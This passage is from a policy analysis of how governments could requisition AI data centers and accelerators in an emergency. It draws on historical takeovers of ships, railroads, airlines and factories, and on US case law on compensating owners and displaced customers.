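| European Union | Severe crisis in the single market | Council declares it, Commission sends requests | Doubtful, and companies may refuse | Fair and reasonable price |

### Angary and the Dutch ships

All these laws apply to foreign-owned property inside the country. An older rule of international law, the law of angary, covers foreign property that is there only temporarily. It lets a country at war requisition neutral property within its reach if it has an urgent military need and pays full compensation. Historically the property was mostly ships, but the 1907 Hague rules on neutrality set a similar rule for neutral railway equipment, which a country at war could take only when absolutely necessary and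 had to return as soon as possible.

The United States relied on this right in March 1918. German submarines had caused a severe shortage of shipping, and many merchant ships from the neutral Netherlands were lying idle in American ports. The two governments had negotiated for months, but the Dutch would not let the ships carry troops or war materials. On March 20, President Woodrow Wilson ordered officials to take the ships over, citing both an American statute and the practice of nations. The United States took 87 ships and put American crews on them, while Britain took Dutch ships in its own ports. The Dutch government protested strongly but could not recall any of them. The Americans paid for their use and returned the surviving ships after the war.

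The Dutch restrictions on cargo resemble the limits an AI developer places on the use of its model. Wilson could ignore them once American crews were aboard, because a ship can sail without its owner's cooperation. Accelerators are similar, since an engineer with the right software can use them for nearly any job. A commercial AI service is different because it also needs model weights, access codes and frequent maintenance, much of which the owner may control from another country.

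Angary would rarely be the best legal basis for taking a data center. It applies only in war, so it would not justify a takeover prompted by a peacetime technological race. A data center is a permanent installation, so the host country can use the same domestic laws it applies to local companies. Angary might matter more for a shipment of accelerators passing through a neutral owner's warehouse in a country at war.

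After a requisition, the owner's home state can demand payment. In 1917 the United States requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian buyers. Norway took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1922 a tribunal in The Hague awarded it about $12 million. The tribunal treated the buyers' contracts as property the United States had taken. A developer that rents accelerators abroad also holds a contract, so its government might cite the case to claim for the developer's losses as well as those of the cloud company.

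### Orders from two governments

The host state controls the data centre's building, electricity and cables. It can send in police, replace the managers and prosecute local staff who refuse orders. Russia used such powers after companies tried to leave during the war in Ukraine. Kwiatkowski recounts that in 2023 the government put the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under "temporary management".

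The home state has power over the parent company, its executives and the engineers at headquarters. It can order them to stop supplying software, spare parts and technical help, or to close the foreign customer's account. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 also cut off users abroad.

In 1982, France and the United States gave conflicting orders to Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company. President Ronald Reagan had barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France used its requisition law to order Dresser France to deliver the compressors it had promised for the project. The company shipped them, and the United States then cut it off from American goods and technology. According to accounts of the dispute, the parent company also shut the subsidiary out of a computer in Pittsburgh that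 held technical data it needed. France obtained the finished compressors but could not restore access to that computer. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November.

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with headquarters in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished many of its chips, and European carmakers soon faced shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had lawful control over the headquarters, but China controlled a production step that the company could not quickly replace.

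The weights could be the hardest part of an AI service to replace. While a model is running, the data center's machines must hold a working copy of its weights in memory. The copy on disk is normally encrypted, and the keys may come from a system abroad. If the company learns of a takeover, it can withdraw the keys, delete the stored copy and shut the machines down. Officials could prevent this by cutting the site's outside connections first, but the service might then fail because it could no longer check users' accounts, assign requests or renew its keys. Officials might recover the weights from the machines' memory, but this would be difficult, and a power failure could erase that copy.

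Disabling the chips remotely is harder. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches. The host country's engineers could wipe the machines, install their own software and use them to run an open-weight model or experiments. They would probably have more trouble with Google's TPUs, because far fewer people outside Google have experience running them at scale. A ban on repairs and software updates would degrade any fleet over several months, but it might not matter much in an emergency lasting a few weeks.

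A company's home state can also use the company's fleet abroad if the host country allows it. The US government could place a priority order with an American cloud company, which might fill it from accelerators abroad. Roughly one-fifth of the capacity outside China is also outside the United States, and this lets Washington use some of it. The host could end the arrangement by disconnecting the site.

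### An American data center in Europe or the Gulf

Suppose the cloud company owns 30,000 accelerators near Paris, and an American developer uses them to run its chatbot. After a cyberattack on hospitals, the French government requisitions the data center and orders the cloud company's French subsidiary to keep the model running for emergency services. The US government would have little reason to object, and the developer would probably cooperate. The order would give French agencies priority without anyone having to break into a machine.

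The outcome would be less certain if the United States wanted the same capacity for its own emergency. The parent could face an American order to serve the Defense Department while its French subsidiary faced a French order to serve hospitals. France could enforce its order at the site and keep the chips, but it would need another model if the developer withdrew its own on Washington's orders. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain American laws, would offer little help because it covers listed sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran, not the Defense Production Act.

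Some cloud companies have started to reduce this dependence. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud, located in Germany, so that staff living in the EU could keep it running if it lost contact with the rest of the company. This would make it harder for the US government to shut the site down and easier for a European government to take it over. The European government might still not have access to a leading American model, because the developer might never have stored a copy there.

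In the Gulf, the emergency could easily be a war. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones after the American and Israeli attack in February 2026, and its strikes hit three Amazon sites, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. If a Gulf state took over a similar site with 30,000 accelerators, it would not need to rely on angary, a belligerent's right to requisition neutral property. Angary would not apply anyway if the United States were fighting in the same war, because American property would not be neutral. If the United States stayed out, the Gulf state could cite angary as an additional argument but would owe full compensation.

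Without the developer's help, the Gulf state would get only the chips, but these could still be very valuable for research. If its national laboratory already had 5,000 accelerators and each of the 30,000 seized chips were 70% as useful as one of those, the compute multiplier would be 1 + (0.7 × 30,000)/5,000, or 5.2. The same chips would add only a few percent to a leading American developer's research compute. The laboratory would need enough skilled staff to use the chips.

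The need for more chips would probably do more than anything else to deter a Gulf government from seizing a fleet. In 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A seizure would put later shipments and American military protection at risk, and without new chips the fleet would soon become outdated. These risks would deter the government much less if it thought it might lose a war.

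A host country can also give up its powers in advance. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats an Estonian government data center on its territory much like an embassy, which officials may not enter without permission. Saudi Arabia proposed a law in 2025 that would allow similar "data embassies" for foreign governments and companies. A treaty of this kind could protect an American fleet from lawful requisition. It would not physically stop a government willing to break it, so a developer worried about theft would still have good reason to keep its most valuable weights at home.

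## Running a service after the state takes it over

A government with a legal right to a data center still has to keep it working from the day of the takeover. The United States took over its railroads in 1917 and its merchant ships and many of its airliners in the Second World War, and Britain took merchant ships for the Falklands War in 1982. Each time, the state redirected the service but kept most of the people who ran it. An AI service would depend on its existing staff at least as much, because often only one company has a model's weights and the experience of running it.

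### Four services and a factory

The table compares these takeovers with the conversion of American car plants in 1942, when the government wanted factories to make a different product.

| Case | Legal act | Share taken | Time until use | Who ran it | Cost to civilians | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | Presidential proclamation under a 1916 law | Nearly the whole network | 2 days | Railroad staff under a federal director general | Fewer passenger trains, higher fares and freight rates | After 26 months, under an act of Congress |
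| US merchant ships, 1942–1946 | Executive order, February 7, 1942 | Nearly all ocean-going ships, about 1,340 at the start | Requisitions began at once | Shipping companies as paid agents, with civilian crews | Canceled coastal sailings | Mostly in 1946 |
| US airliners, 1941–1945 | Presidential orders, December 1941 and May 1942 | 200 of 360 | Weeks | Airlines under contract, then mostly Army crews | Fewer seats, with priority for official travelers | In stages, as new aircraft arrived |
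| British merchant ships, 1982 | Order in Council, April 4, 1982 | 52 ships by mid-June, 24 of them by compulsion | 5 days for the first large ships | Civilian crews with a naval officer aboard | Canceled cruises and ferry services | 94 days for one liner, 759 for one tug |
| US car plants, 1942–1945 | War Production Board order, January 1942 | All civilian car production | Months | Car companies as military contractors | Almost no new cars for over three years | Car production resumed in July 1945 |

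The US government took over the railroads after voluntary cooperation had failed. When the country entered the First World War in April 1917, a board of five railroad executives tried to coordinate the lines. The companies still competed for freight, and antitrust law made them wary of pooling it. Government agencies also tagged so many shipments for priority that urgent trains blocked one another on the way to the eastern ports. Rated orders for accelerators could cause similar delays, since priority does little for a customer when most others have it too.

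President Woodrow Wilson proclaimed federal control of the railroads on December 26, 1917, and it began two days later under Treasury Secretary William McAdoo. A year earlier Wilson had asked Congress for power to draft train crews and managers into military service, but the government left most railroad workers in their civilian jobs and raised their pay. The companies' presidents stayed in charge at first. In May 1918 McAdoo replaced them with federal managers, many of them from the same railroads, who answered only to the government. He had rival lines share freight cars, terminals and ticket offices, and sent freight by the best open route regardless of who owned the track. The owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, almost 16 months after the war ended.

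The shipping takeover left the companies with a larger role. A White House order of February 1942 gave a new agency, the War Shipping Administration, control of nearly all American ocean vessels outside the armed forces. According to the agency's final report, *The United States Merchant Marine at War* (1946), shipping companies became its operating agents. They received a fixed fee on top of payment for the use of their ships, while the government decided where the ships went and carried the war risk.

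The agency soon ran short of crews. In the spring of 1942, about 45 sailings a month were late because ships lacked seamen. The agency trained new ones, and in 1943 Congress guaranteed former seamen their jobs ashore if they went back to sea. By the end of that year the delays had fallen to two or three a fortnight, even though the fleet was growing fast. The number of seamen rose from about 55,000 at the start of the war to a peak of 250,000, all of them civilians. In January 1942 officials also asked coastal lines to cancel planned sailings because the government was taking every ship over 5,000 tons, as the Wairarapa Times-Age's *American Ships* (1942) reported.

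Edgar Gorrell of the airlines' trade association drafted a wartime mobilization plan in 1937, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Air Transport Command and the Airlines During World War II*. In December 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the secretary of war to take any part of any airline. In May 1942 he ordered the secretary to take every airliner except 200 DC-3s, then the standard model. The armed forces took 200 of the country's 360 airliners, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Air Transport Command and Airlines During World War II* (2020).

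The Army then handed many of these aircraft back to the airlines to fly under contract because, as Time's *AIR* explained during the war, it had few or no people with experience of worldwide operations. Airlines were then flying about 60% of the Army's overseas air loads, but Time reported that the Army expected that share to fall to 10% by the end of the year as it trained its own crews. The Army also gave airline executives military rank, and the president of American Airlines became chief of staff of its transport command.

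The arrangement between the Army and the airlines caused friction, according to the official Army Air Forces history, *The Air Transport Command*. Airline staff resented what they saw as Army interference, and some put their company's convenience first. Local commanders also diverted passing aircraft to their own emergencies. The War Department banned this in September 1942, except when a flight's own security required a delay. Officials allocating AI accelerators would need a similar rule, because every agency could find an urgent use for accelerators assigned to another. The aircraft were also poorly suited to cargo. A DC-3's body stood too high off the ground to load easily from a truck. Similarly, accelerators set up to serve users may be less useful for training.

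Britain had the least time to prepare. The government issued its requisition order on the evening of April 4, 1982, two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. The liner *Canberra* and the ferry *Elk* sailed on April 9, according to Messinger's *Ships Taken Up From Trade*. The navy added equipment such as helicopter decks and refueling gear to the ships, and the longest conversion took 16 days, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

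Officials took only about one ship for every four they inspected. Chapman, who coordinated part of the work, writes in *Merchant Ships Conversion for R.A.S* that they often had no drawings, so teams had to visit each ship to see what work it needed, and some ships proved unsuitable. A state that took over data centers without an inventory would probably face the same delay.

Chartering worked for about half of the ships. Some owners, including the shipping company P&O, insisted on requisition because a compulsory order released them from their existing contracts. A cloud company willing to help might ask for an order for the same reason.

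Most of the British ships kept their civilian crews. A senior naval officer on board could direct a ship's movements even if its master thought them dangerous. Crews received a 150% bonus for entering the South Atlantic, and a declaration of active service put them under naval discipline. P&O alone had 860 volunteers, according to P&O Heritage's *South to the Falklands*. The exceptions were five minesweeping trawlers, which the navy staffed with its own sailors, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1982). The commander of the task force wrote in The London Gazette (1982) that he could not have mounted the operation without the cooperation of owners, masters and crews.

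By the end of October the government had paid the owners about £120 million for hire and running costs, according to Hansard. It paid another £29 million for supplies and for losses resulting from the takeover. *Canberra* returned home in July, but other ships stayed much longer. The tug *Irishman* spent 759 days on charter (Hansard, 1984).

American car plants took longer to become useful because they had to make different products. The last civilian cars left the lines in February 1942. Companies then removed or rebuilt much of their machinery and retrained workers to make tanks, engines and aircraft. Ford built a separate bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. It delivered its first complete aircraft in autumn 1942 but did not reach its planned rate of one an hour until 1944.

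Running an existing AI model for emergency services would require little conversion, much more like redirecting a ship than retooling a factory. Using the capacity for AI research would require more changes, but nearly all would be to software. Officials could therefore hope to start within days if the service's staff stayed.

### Handing over an AI fleet

Suppose the state takes over the cloud company's 100,000 accelerators, which all run one developer's chatbot. It wants 60,000 for AI research and will leave the other 40,000 for hospitals, utilities and other essential users. No government has published a procedure for this, so the numbers and times below are illustrative.

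The Falklands arrangement is probably the best model for taking control on the first day without interrupting the service. Engineers at both companies would keep their jobs, and an official with authority to give orders would join each operations room. The official's first instructions would be to keep the machines running and not to delete weights, withdraw encryption keys or change who has access. Guards could secure the building within hours, but securing the computers would take longer because the service depends on outside connections that officials could not simply cut. Officials could limit remote access to a short list of engineers, have a second person approve any sensitive command, and log every command on a system that those engineers cannot alter.

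To protect essential users, officials would have to ask the firms that build the model into their own software for a list of customers who must stay connected. The developer would then give those customers' requests high priority. Some hospitals would be missing from the list and would find out when their service stopped. An emergency telephone line that could restore an account within minutes would help them more than a complete list that took three weeks to compile.

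The chatbot needs 95,000 accelerators at its busiest hour. If officials plan to leave only 40,000, the developer must first turn away work that needs 55,000. It could close the service to free users, stop video generation and then limit paying customers who are not on the essential list. If officials took the machines before the developer did this, the remaining machines would receive the same requests, which could slow the service for everyone, including hospitals.

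Engineers can then "drain" the machines by sending them no new requests and letting them finish their current ones. A chatbot usually finishes an answer in seconds or minutes, but an AI agent may have been working on a task for hours. The developer would have to save the agent's progress or let it finish the task. If engineers drained 5,000 accelerators every six hours and checked the essential service after each batch, they would free all 60,000 in three days. They could go faster overnight, when fewer people use the chatbot.

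The quickest way to start the research is to leave the model on the machines and use it to run research agents instead of serving customers. The agents could write code, plan experiments and analyze results almost as soon as the machines became free, because the serving software would stay the same.

Experiments and training need more preparation. Engineers would erase customers' data, install research software, set up a system to divide the machines among projects, and test the chips and the connections between them. They would also need to bring in data. Copying 10 petabytes (10¹⁶ bytes) over a connection that carries 400 billion bits a second would take

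(8 × 10¹⁶ bits) / (4 × 10¹¹ bits per second) = 200,000 seconds,

or about 56 hours. Small experiments might therefore begin within a week. A large training run could take weeks longer to prepare, because a fault in one machine can interrupt thousands of others.

**Obtaining the weights**

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte, which a 400-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in 20 seconds. Getting the developer to hand over the weights and then keeping them safe is harder. An order for the model's outputs alone avoids both problems and would be enough for many research agents. Researchers who want to retrain the model or study its internal workings would need the weights themselves, and every additional copy would give foreign intelligence services another target.

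A classified project would also have to move its work onto separate networks and use staff with security clearances. Clearing new people can take months, so the first phase would probably have to rely on unclassified research and on the few engineers who already had clearance.

Combining rival companies' AI fleets would be harder than combining railroads. McAdoo could send one company's freight cars over another's track because American railroads had used nearly the same gauge since the 1880s. AI companies have no such common standard. One fleet may use Nvidia's GPUs and another Google's TPUs, and software that runs well on one may need weeks of changes to run well on the other. Even with identical chips, it would be hard to spread a single training run across distant sites.

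A combined project could leave each company's fleet as it is and have a central office send each job to a fleet that suits it. One developer's site might handle a training run while the others ran small experiments and agents. This would capture much of the benefit of pooling for research that does not need one huge machine. It would also let each company's engineers keep operating the hardware and software they know, and see less of their rivals' code. The central office's staff would see a great deal, so companies would want rules against those staff moving to a competitor with what they had learned.

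### Why the chips are not enough

A state that holds only the chips can run an open-weight model or train one of its own. To run the developer's model, it needs the weights and the software that spreads the model over many accelerators. Even with both, new operators would have to learn which faults matter, how to recover from them, and which changes make the model slower or less reliable. Little of this may be written down. The developer's staff also maintain the safeguards against misuse, which a government would still need if thousands of officials and contractors had access.

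Research depends even more on people. Experienced researchers know which experiments have already failed, how to tell a promising result from an error, and which ideas deserve a large share of the chips. A project that gained 60,000 accelerators but lost the developer's researchers might waste much of the new computing capacity.

AI agents could replace some of this staff. An agent that can read the developer's code could help government engineers find faults and adapt research software. But this requires a capable model, so the state would still depend on some developer until it had one running.

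If staff refuse to work, officials should first find out what they object to. Engineers who would not help with autonomous weapons might willingly keep a hospital service running, and the state could assign them to that. Some might worry about legal liability or losing their shares in the company, which a contract could address. The wartime cases suggest that higher pay and a guaranteed job afterward would persuade many others to stay.

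Governments have much less power to compel individuals than to compel companies. The Defense Production Act does not let officials stop engineers from resigning, and the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude. Congress could draft engineers into the armed forces, because courts have long allowed conscription. In May 1946 President Harry Truman asked for power to draft striking railroad workers, and the House passed his bill by a large majority, but the strike ended and the Senate rejected the draft provision. Drafting AI engineers would probably be as controversial, and any mistakes or deliberate delays by reluctant draftees would be hard to detect.

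The state's better option is to find other people to run the service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run Anthropic's models in their own data centers, so their engineers might be able to keep those models running for a while without Anthropic. Officials could also give the requisitioned chips to a rival developer with its own staff and model weights. That would be quicker than building a government team, but moving the rival's software to unfamiliar hardware could take weeks, and the state would be giving one company its competitor's capacity. A government team running an open-weight model would give the state the most independence, but the model might be weaker than the one it replaced.

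These alternatives also affect what the state can demand. The developer can bargain hard over terms if nobody else can run a comparable model, but has much less leverage if two competitors are ready to take over the machines.

### Could the Genesis Mission receive the capacity?

A government that redirects chips to research needs an organization to receive them. The most obvious candidate in the United States is the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy that uses AI to speed up science. Today it could use some additional computing power, but it could not run a large commercial fleet of chips by itself.

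*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House executive order that created the mission, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it does not authorize the Department of Energy to take a company's computing capacity. It directs the energy secretary to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and resources available through industry partners. Companies join through research agreements and other partnerships, and the work depends on funding from Congress.

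The program has grown quickly on this voluntary basis. By November 2026 it had 297 projects at 369 institutions and had brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Companies had pledged $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026), published when the total was slightly lower, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

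At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, $2.5 billion would pay for 1.25 billion hours, or about 143,000 accelerators running for a year. That is an upper limit, because part of the sum is software and companies may value their contributions at list prices. Requisitioning 60,000 accelerators for six months would yield about 263 million hours. The pledges may therefore already provide more computing than a fairly large requisition would. But the credits are spread over hundreds of projects, so the program does not get a single large cluster, and its researchers can use the companies' services only on agreed terms.

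Genesis has some of what a recipient would need. The national laboratories have run large supercomputers for decades, employ people with security clearances, and have procedures for deciding which scientists may use their machines. Many of the program's projects could run separately on different fleets, so it would not need to move every chip to one site. But the laboratories have much less experience keeping a public chatbot or a hospital service running around the clock, and the program does not own the leading commercial models, so it would need the developers to supply both staff and models.

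Its purpose also differs from that of a national project to advance AI itself. The program's goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*), and its projects include nuclear engineering and planning the electricity grid. Accelerators that simulate power grids do not count toward the compute multiplier *m*, which covers only AI research. The order does allow the program to train scientific models and build research agents, so officials could expand that work if they had enough money and suitable staff.

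Money may already be causing tension. Zhang reported that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the program, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the state requisitioned capacity, Congress would have to cover the further costs of rental, electricity and staff.

The program is not designed for emergencies either. The order gave the department 270 days to try to show a first working version of the platform on a single scientific problem, whereas *Canberra* left for the South Atlantic five days after the order to requisition it. Genesis could move faster if the department signed agreements with cloud companies and developers in advance, tested the transfer of a few thousand accelerators, and chose which projects would get more machines first. It would also need separate legal authority to compel companies that declined to take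 part. Rated orders could provide that authority only for projects that qualify as national defense.

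## Paying owners and displacing customers

A takeover large enough for a national research project would cost the US government billions of dollars in rent. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The owners of the machines would therefore have a strong claim, but customers who lost their AI service would probably have none.

### When the government has to pay

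Owners have their best case for compensation when the government takes physical possession. On May 1, 1943, the government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a nationwide strike. Mine officials kept running them as the government's agents, with American flags flying and signs reading "United States Property" on display. When one owner sued, all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the seizure was a taking. Seizing a data center and keeping its engineers at work under a federal official would very probably be a taking too. This applies even though chips are movable, because the Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay for goods it takes as well as land.

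Gold mine owners received no compensation for a wartime shutdown. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping to free equipment and skilled miners for copper and other scarce metals. The order lasted until June 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied the mines, used their equipment or made the owners sell it. The Court treated the owners' losses as incidental to lawful wartime regulation.

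A government that only wants to deny capacity to someone might therefore pay nothing. If it ordered a company to switch off 60,000 accelerators, it could cite the gold mine ruling, but if it used the same machines for research, it would owe rent. Officials might be tempted to shut down a chatbot first and then offer a low price for the idle chips. A court could treat the two steps as one taking, especially if the same officials planned both. The gold mine ruling would also be a weaker precedent in peacetime, since the Court relied heavily on the needs of the war.

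A rated order compels a sale, but the company receives its usual commercial price, so it would normally have little left to claim.

### Valuing a temporary taking

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945). In June 1942 the government took a year's use of about 93,000 square feet in a Chicago warehouse, which General Motors held on a 20-year lease and had filled with car parts. A jury awarded about $38,600, roughly the normal rent for empty space. General Motors offered to prove that it had spent over $46,000 on moving its goods and lost over $31,000 in fixtures, while still owing its landlord about $40,000 for the year.

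The Court held that the government owed the rent a long-term tenant would charge a temporary occupier. Moving costs count as evidence of that rent, and the government must pay separately for fixtures it destroys. Lost goodwill and damage to the business do not count. A cloud company could therefore ask for a short-term price instead of the discounted price in its multi-year contracts, and could cite the cost of clearing and later restoring the machines to support a higher figure.

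Four years later, the Supreme Court went further in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army had used a family company's laundry in Omaha from November 1942 to March 1946, keeping on most of the 180 employees and one of the three brothers who owned it. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. The lower courts awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776 for unusual wear, but nothing for the loss of customers the company had spent years winning.

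The justices held, by five votes to four, that the government must also pay for any value those customer relationships would have had to a buyer during the occupation. This is part of a firm's going-concern value, its worth as a working business beyond its physical assets. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army washed no civilian laundry and so had never used the customer lists. The majority looked instead at the owner's loss, because the company could not reasonably have opened a second laundry for a few years and then run both when the Army returned the first.

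Kimball Laundry still had to prove the value with "solid evidence". The Court suggested looking at earnings above a normal return on the plant, spending to win new customers, or gross income. It added that a business losing money might still have valuable customers, which would help AI developers that sell below cost in order to grow.

A developer that kept 40% of its fleet, or could rent chips elsewhere, would have a weaker claim than the laundry. But a very large requisition might leave no chips to rent, which would put the developer in much the same position as the laundry.

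The coal case raised the separate question of who bears operating losses. The Pewee mine lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court awarded only $2,241.26, to cover wage concessions the government had ordered. The Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the government must bear the losses of a business it runs, like any other proprietor. Justice Stanley Reed, the fifth vote, would have made it pay only for losses it caused.

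Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the government had been running the company then, it would have had to cover the whole loss under the four justices' principle, but only the part added by its own decisions under Reed's. Reed's view is probably the safer guide, since the award would have failed without his vote.

None of these rules gives the owner a share of what the government gains. The cloud company would receive the same rent whether the research project trained a model worth $100 billion or officials left the machines idle because they could not find enough researchers.

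Model weights would be harder to value. Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, but developers rarely sell copies of their leading models, so the weights have no market price. A court might start with what cloud companies pay for the right to offer a developer's model. The developer would want much more compensation if a government copy leaked.

### Displaced customers and developers that rent

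In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire 1918 plate production and told the company not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia said this cost it $990,000.

In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied Omnia compensation for the loss of its steel contract. The justices accepted that a contract is property, but reasoned that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, which had merely become impossible to perform. If the government had to compensate for such losses, they reasoned, its wartime takeovers of railroads, shipyards and factories would have made it liable for an "appalling number" of private contracts.

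A hospital or software firm that subscribes to a chatbot is in much the same position as Omnia. Denying these customers compensation keeps mobilization affordable but hides much of its cost. If a takeover required $10 billion in rent and cost customers $30 billion in lost work, the federal budget would include only the $10 billion, so officials would have less reason to ask whether they needed so many machines.

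A developer that rents its accelerators might have a stronger claim to compensation than its own customers. In December 1917 the secretary of war requisitioned all the electricity that a canal above Niagara Falls could generate. The International Paper Company had a right to 730 of the canal's 10,000 cubic feet of water per second, and it lost that water for almost ten months. New York law treated the right as real estate, so the Supreme Court held in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) that the government had taken the company's own property.

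A developer that leases an entire building of identified machines could make a similar argument. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 might qualify, depending on its terms. A developer that buys a quantity of computing, which the cloud company may supply from any machine it chooses, seems closer to Omnia's position.

The developer might also recover if the government took over its side of the contract. The Supreme Court found a taking in *Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924), where officials requisitioned an unfinished ship and gained the benefit of the customer's plans, payments and low price. A state that used a developer's prepaid accelerators at the developer's contract price would be doing something very similar.

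The developer's contract could also defeat its claim. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a tenant had no right to compensation if the lease said it would end automatically when the government condemned the building. If a cloud contract had a similar clause, the government could end up paying rent to the cloud company and nothing to the developer.

### The liability shield and its limits

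Displaced customers might sue the cloud company. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, bars damages for any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a company that doubts an order's legality can still obey it with little risk of owing its customers damages. Section 707 is exempt from the Act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

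The shield does not make the government cover a company's costs from lawsuits. During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange. The companies later settled lawsuits by veterans and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, six to two, in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), because section 707 provides immunity but not indemnity. A cloud company would have to pay its own lawyers and any damages a court awarded despite the shield.

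The scope of the immunity is also unsettled. In *Hercules*, the Justice Department argued that section 707 covers only claims by customers whose orders the company delays or displaces, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question. Under that reading, the immunity would prevent a hospital from suing over lost service, but might not prevent a suit by a patient injured during the outage.

The immunity covers only orders under the Act. A company that volunteered its machines, or gave them up under another seizure law, would need some other legal protection. A company that cut off more customers than the order required could face claims for the excess. Customers could probably still demand refunds for service they had paid for and never received, and a foreign court might ignore the American immunity.

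A careful cloud company would ask the government to indemnify it before handing over its machines. The Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money Congress has not appropriated, generally rules out open-ended indemnity. But other statutes allow indemnity in some defense contracts, so officials could offer it if they arranged it in advance.

### One million accelerators for 180 days

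Suppose the government takes one million accelerators for 180 days and a court sets the rent at $2.50 an hour:

1,000,000 × 24 × 180 × $2.50 = $10.8 billion

Each 10-cent change in the hourly price changes the compensation by $432 million. A court would use the market rate at the time of the taking. Companies negotiate deals this large in private, but OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives a rough idea of what a very large customer pays. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet reached 1.74 million H100e by the end of that year. If the fleet tripled during the year, in line with growth in the world's stock, it averaged about 1.06 million H100e, and OpenAI paid about $1.75 an hour for each.

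At $1.75 an hour, the rent would be $7.6 billion. That rate is probably too low for a requisition, because it comes from long contracts and is a year old. Under the *General Motors* rule, owners could claim the higher price of a short rental. At $4 an hour, they would receive $17.3 billion. They could not collect all of a price spike that the requisition caused, because the Court held in *United States v. Cors* (1949) that the government need not pay for value created by its own wartime demand.

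Customer relationships could add several billion dollars. Suppose one company owns the million accelerators and would have earned $20 billion from them in the 180 days. Subtracting $10.8 billion for the machines and $5 billion for staff, other costs and a normal profit leaves $4.2 billion, a rough measure of what its customer relationships contributed. The example also assumes that 10,000 machines come back ruined, at $30,000 each, and that a tenth of the customers stay away for two years.

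| Loss | Amount | Running total | Would the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at $2.50 an hour | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion | Yes |
| Ruined machines | $0.3 billion | $11.1 billion | Yes |
| Customer relationships during the 180 days | $4.2 billion | $15.3 billion | Only if the company proves their value and could not serve the customers elsewhere |
| Customers who stay away afterward | $1.7 billion | $17.0 billion | Probably not |

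Compensation for the last loss is doubtful because *Kimball Laundry* limited payment to the value of the customer relationships during the occupation. If one company owned the chips and a separate developer served the customers, the owner would claim the losses in the first two rows. The developer could claim the loss in the third only if it had a property right in the machines, or perhaps if officials took over its contract.

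### Who must provide the money

Only Congress can appropriate the money. An agency that places a rated order pays from its own budget, so the Defense Department could rent some accelerators with its existing computing funds. Renting a million accelerators would cost $60 million a day, which few agencies could cover for long.

Purchases under Title III of the Act are paid for from the Defense Production Act Fund. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed using the fund to buy GPUs. The fund may carry over no more than $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. That amount would rent the million accelerators for 12.5 days. H.R. 7688, the bill to extend the Act, would raise the cap to $2 billion, enough for about 33 days.

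Title III purchases above $50 million also need approval from Congress, and spending in the example would reach that amount in 20 hours. The president can waive the requirement in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall. Presidents often waive Title III's restrictions, Dodge notes, but a waiver would not add money to the fund.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for the Act, nearly three times the rent in the example, according to the Congressional Research Service. But $18.8 billion was for critical chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions. The remaining $11.6 billion would be just enough to cover the rent if officials spent it on nothing else. Energy companies are already competing for the Act's money, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October.

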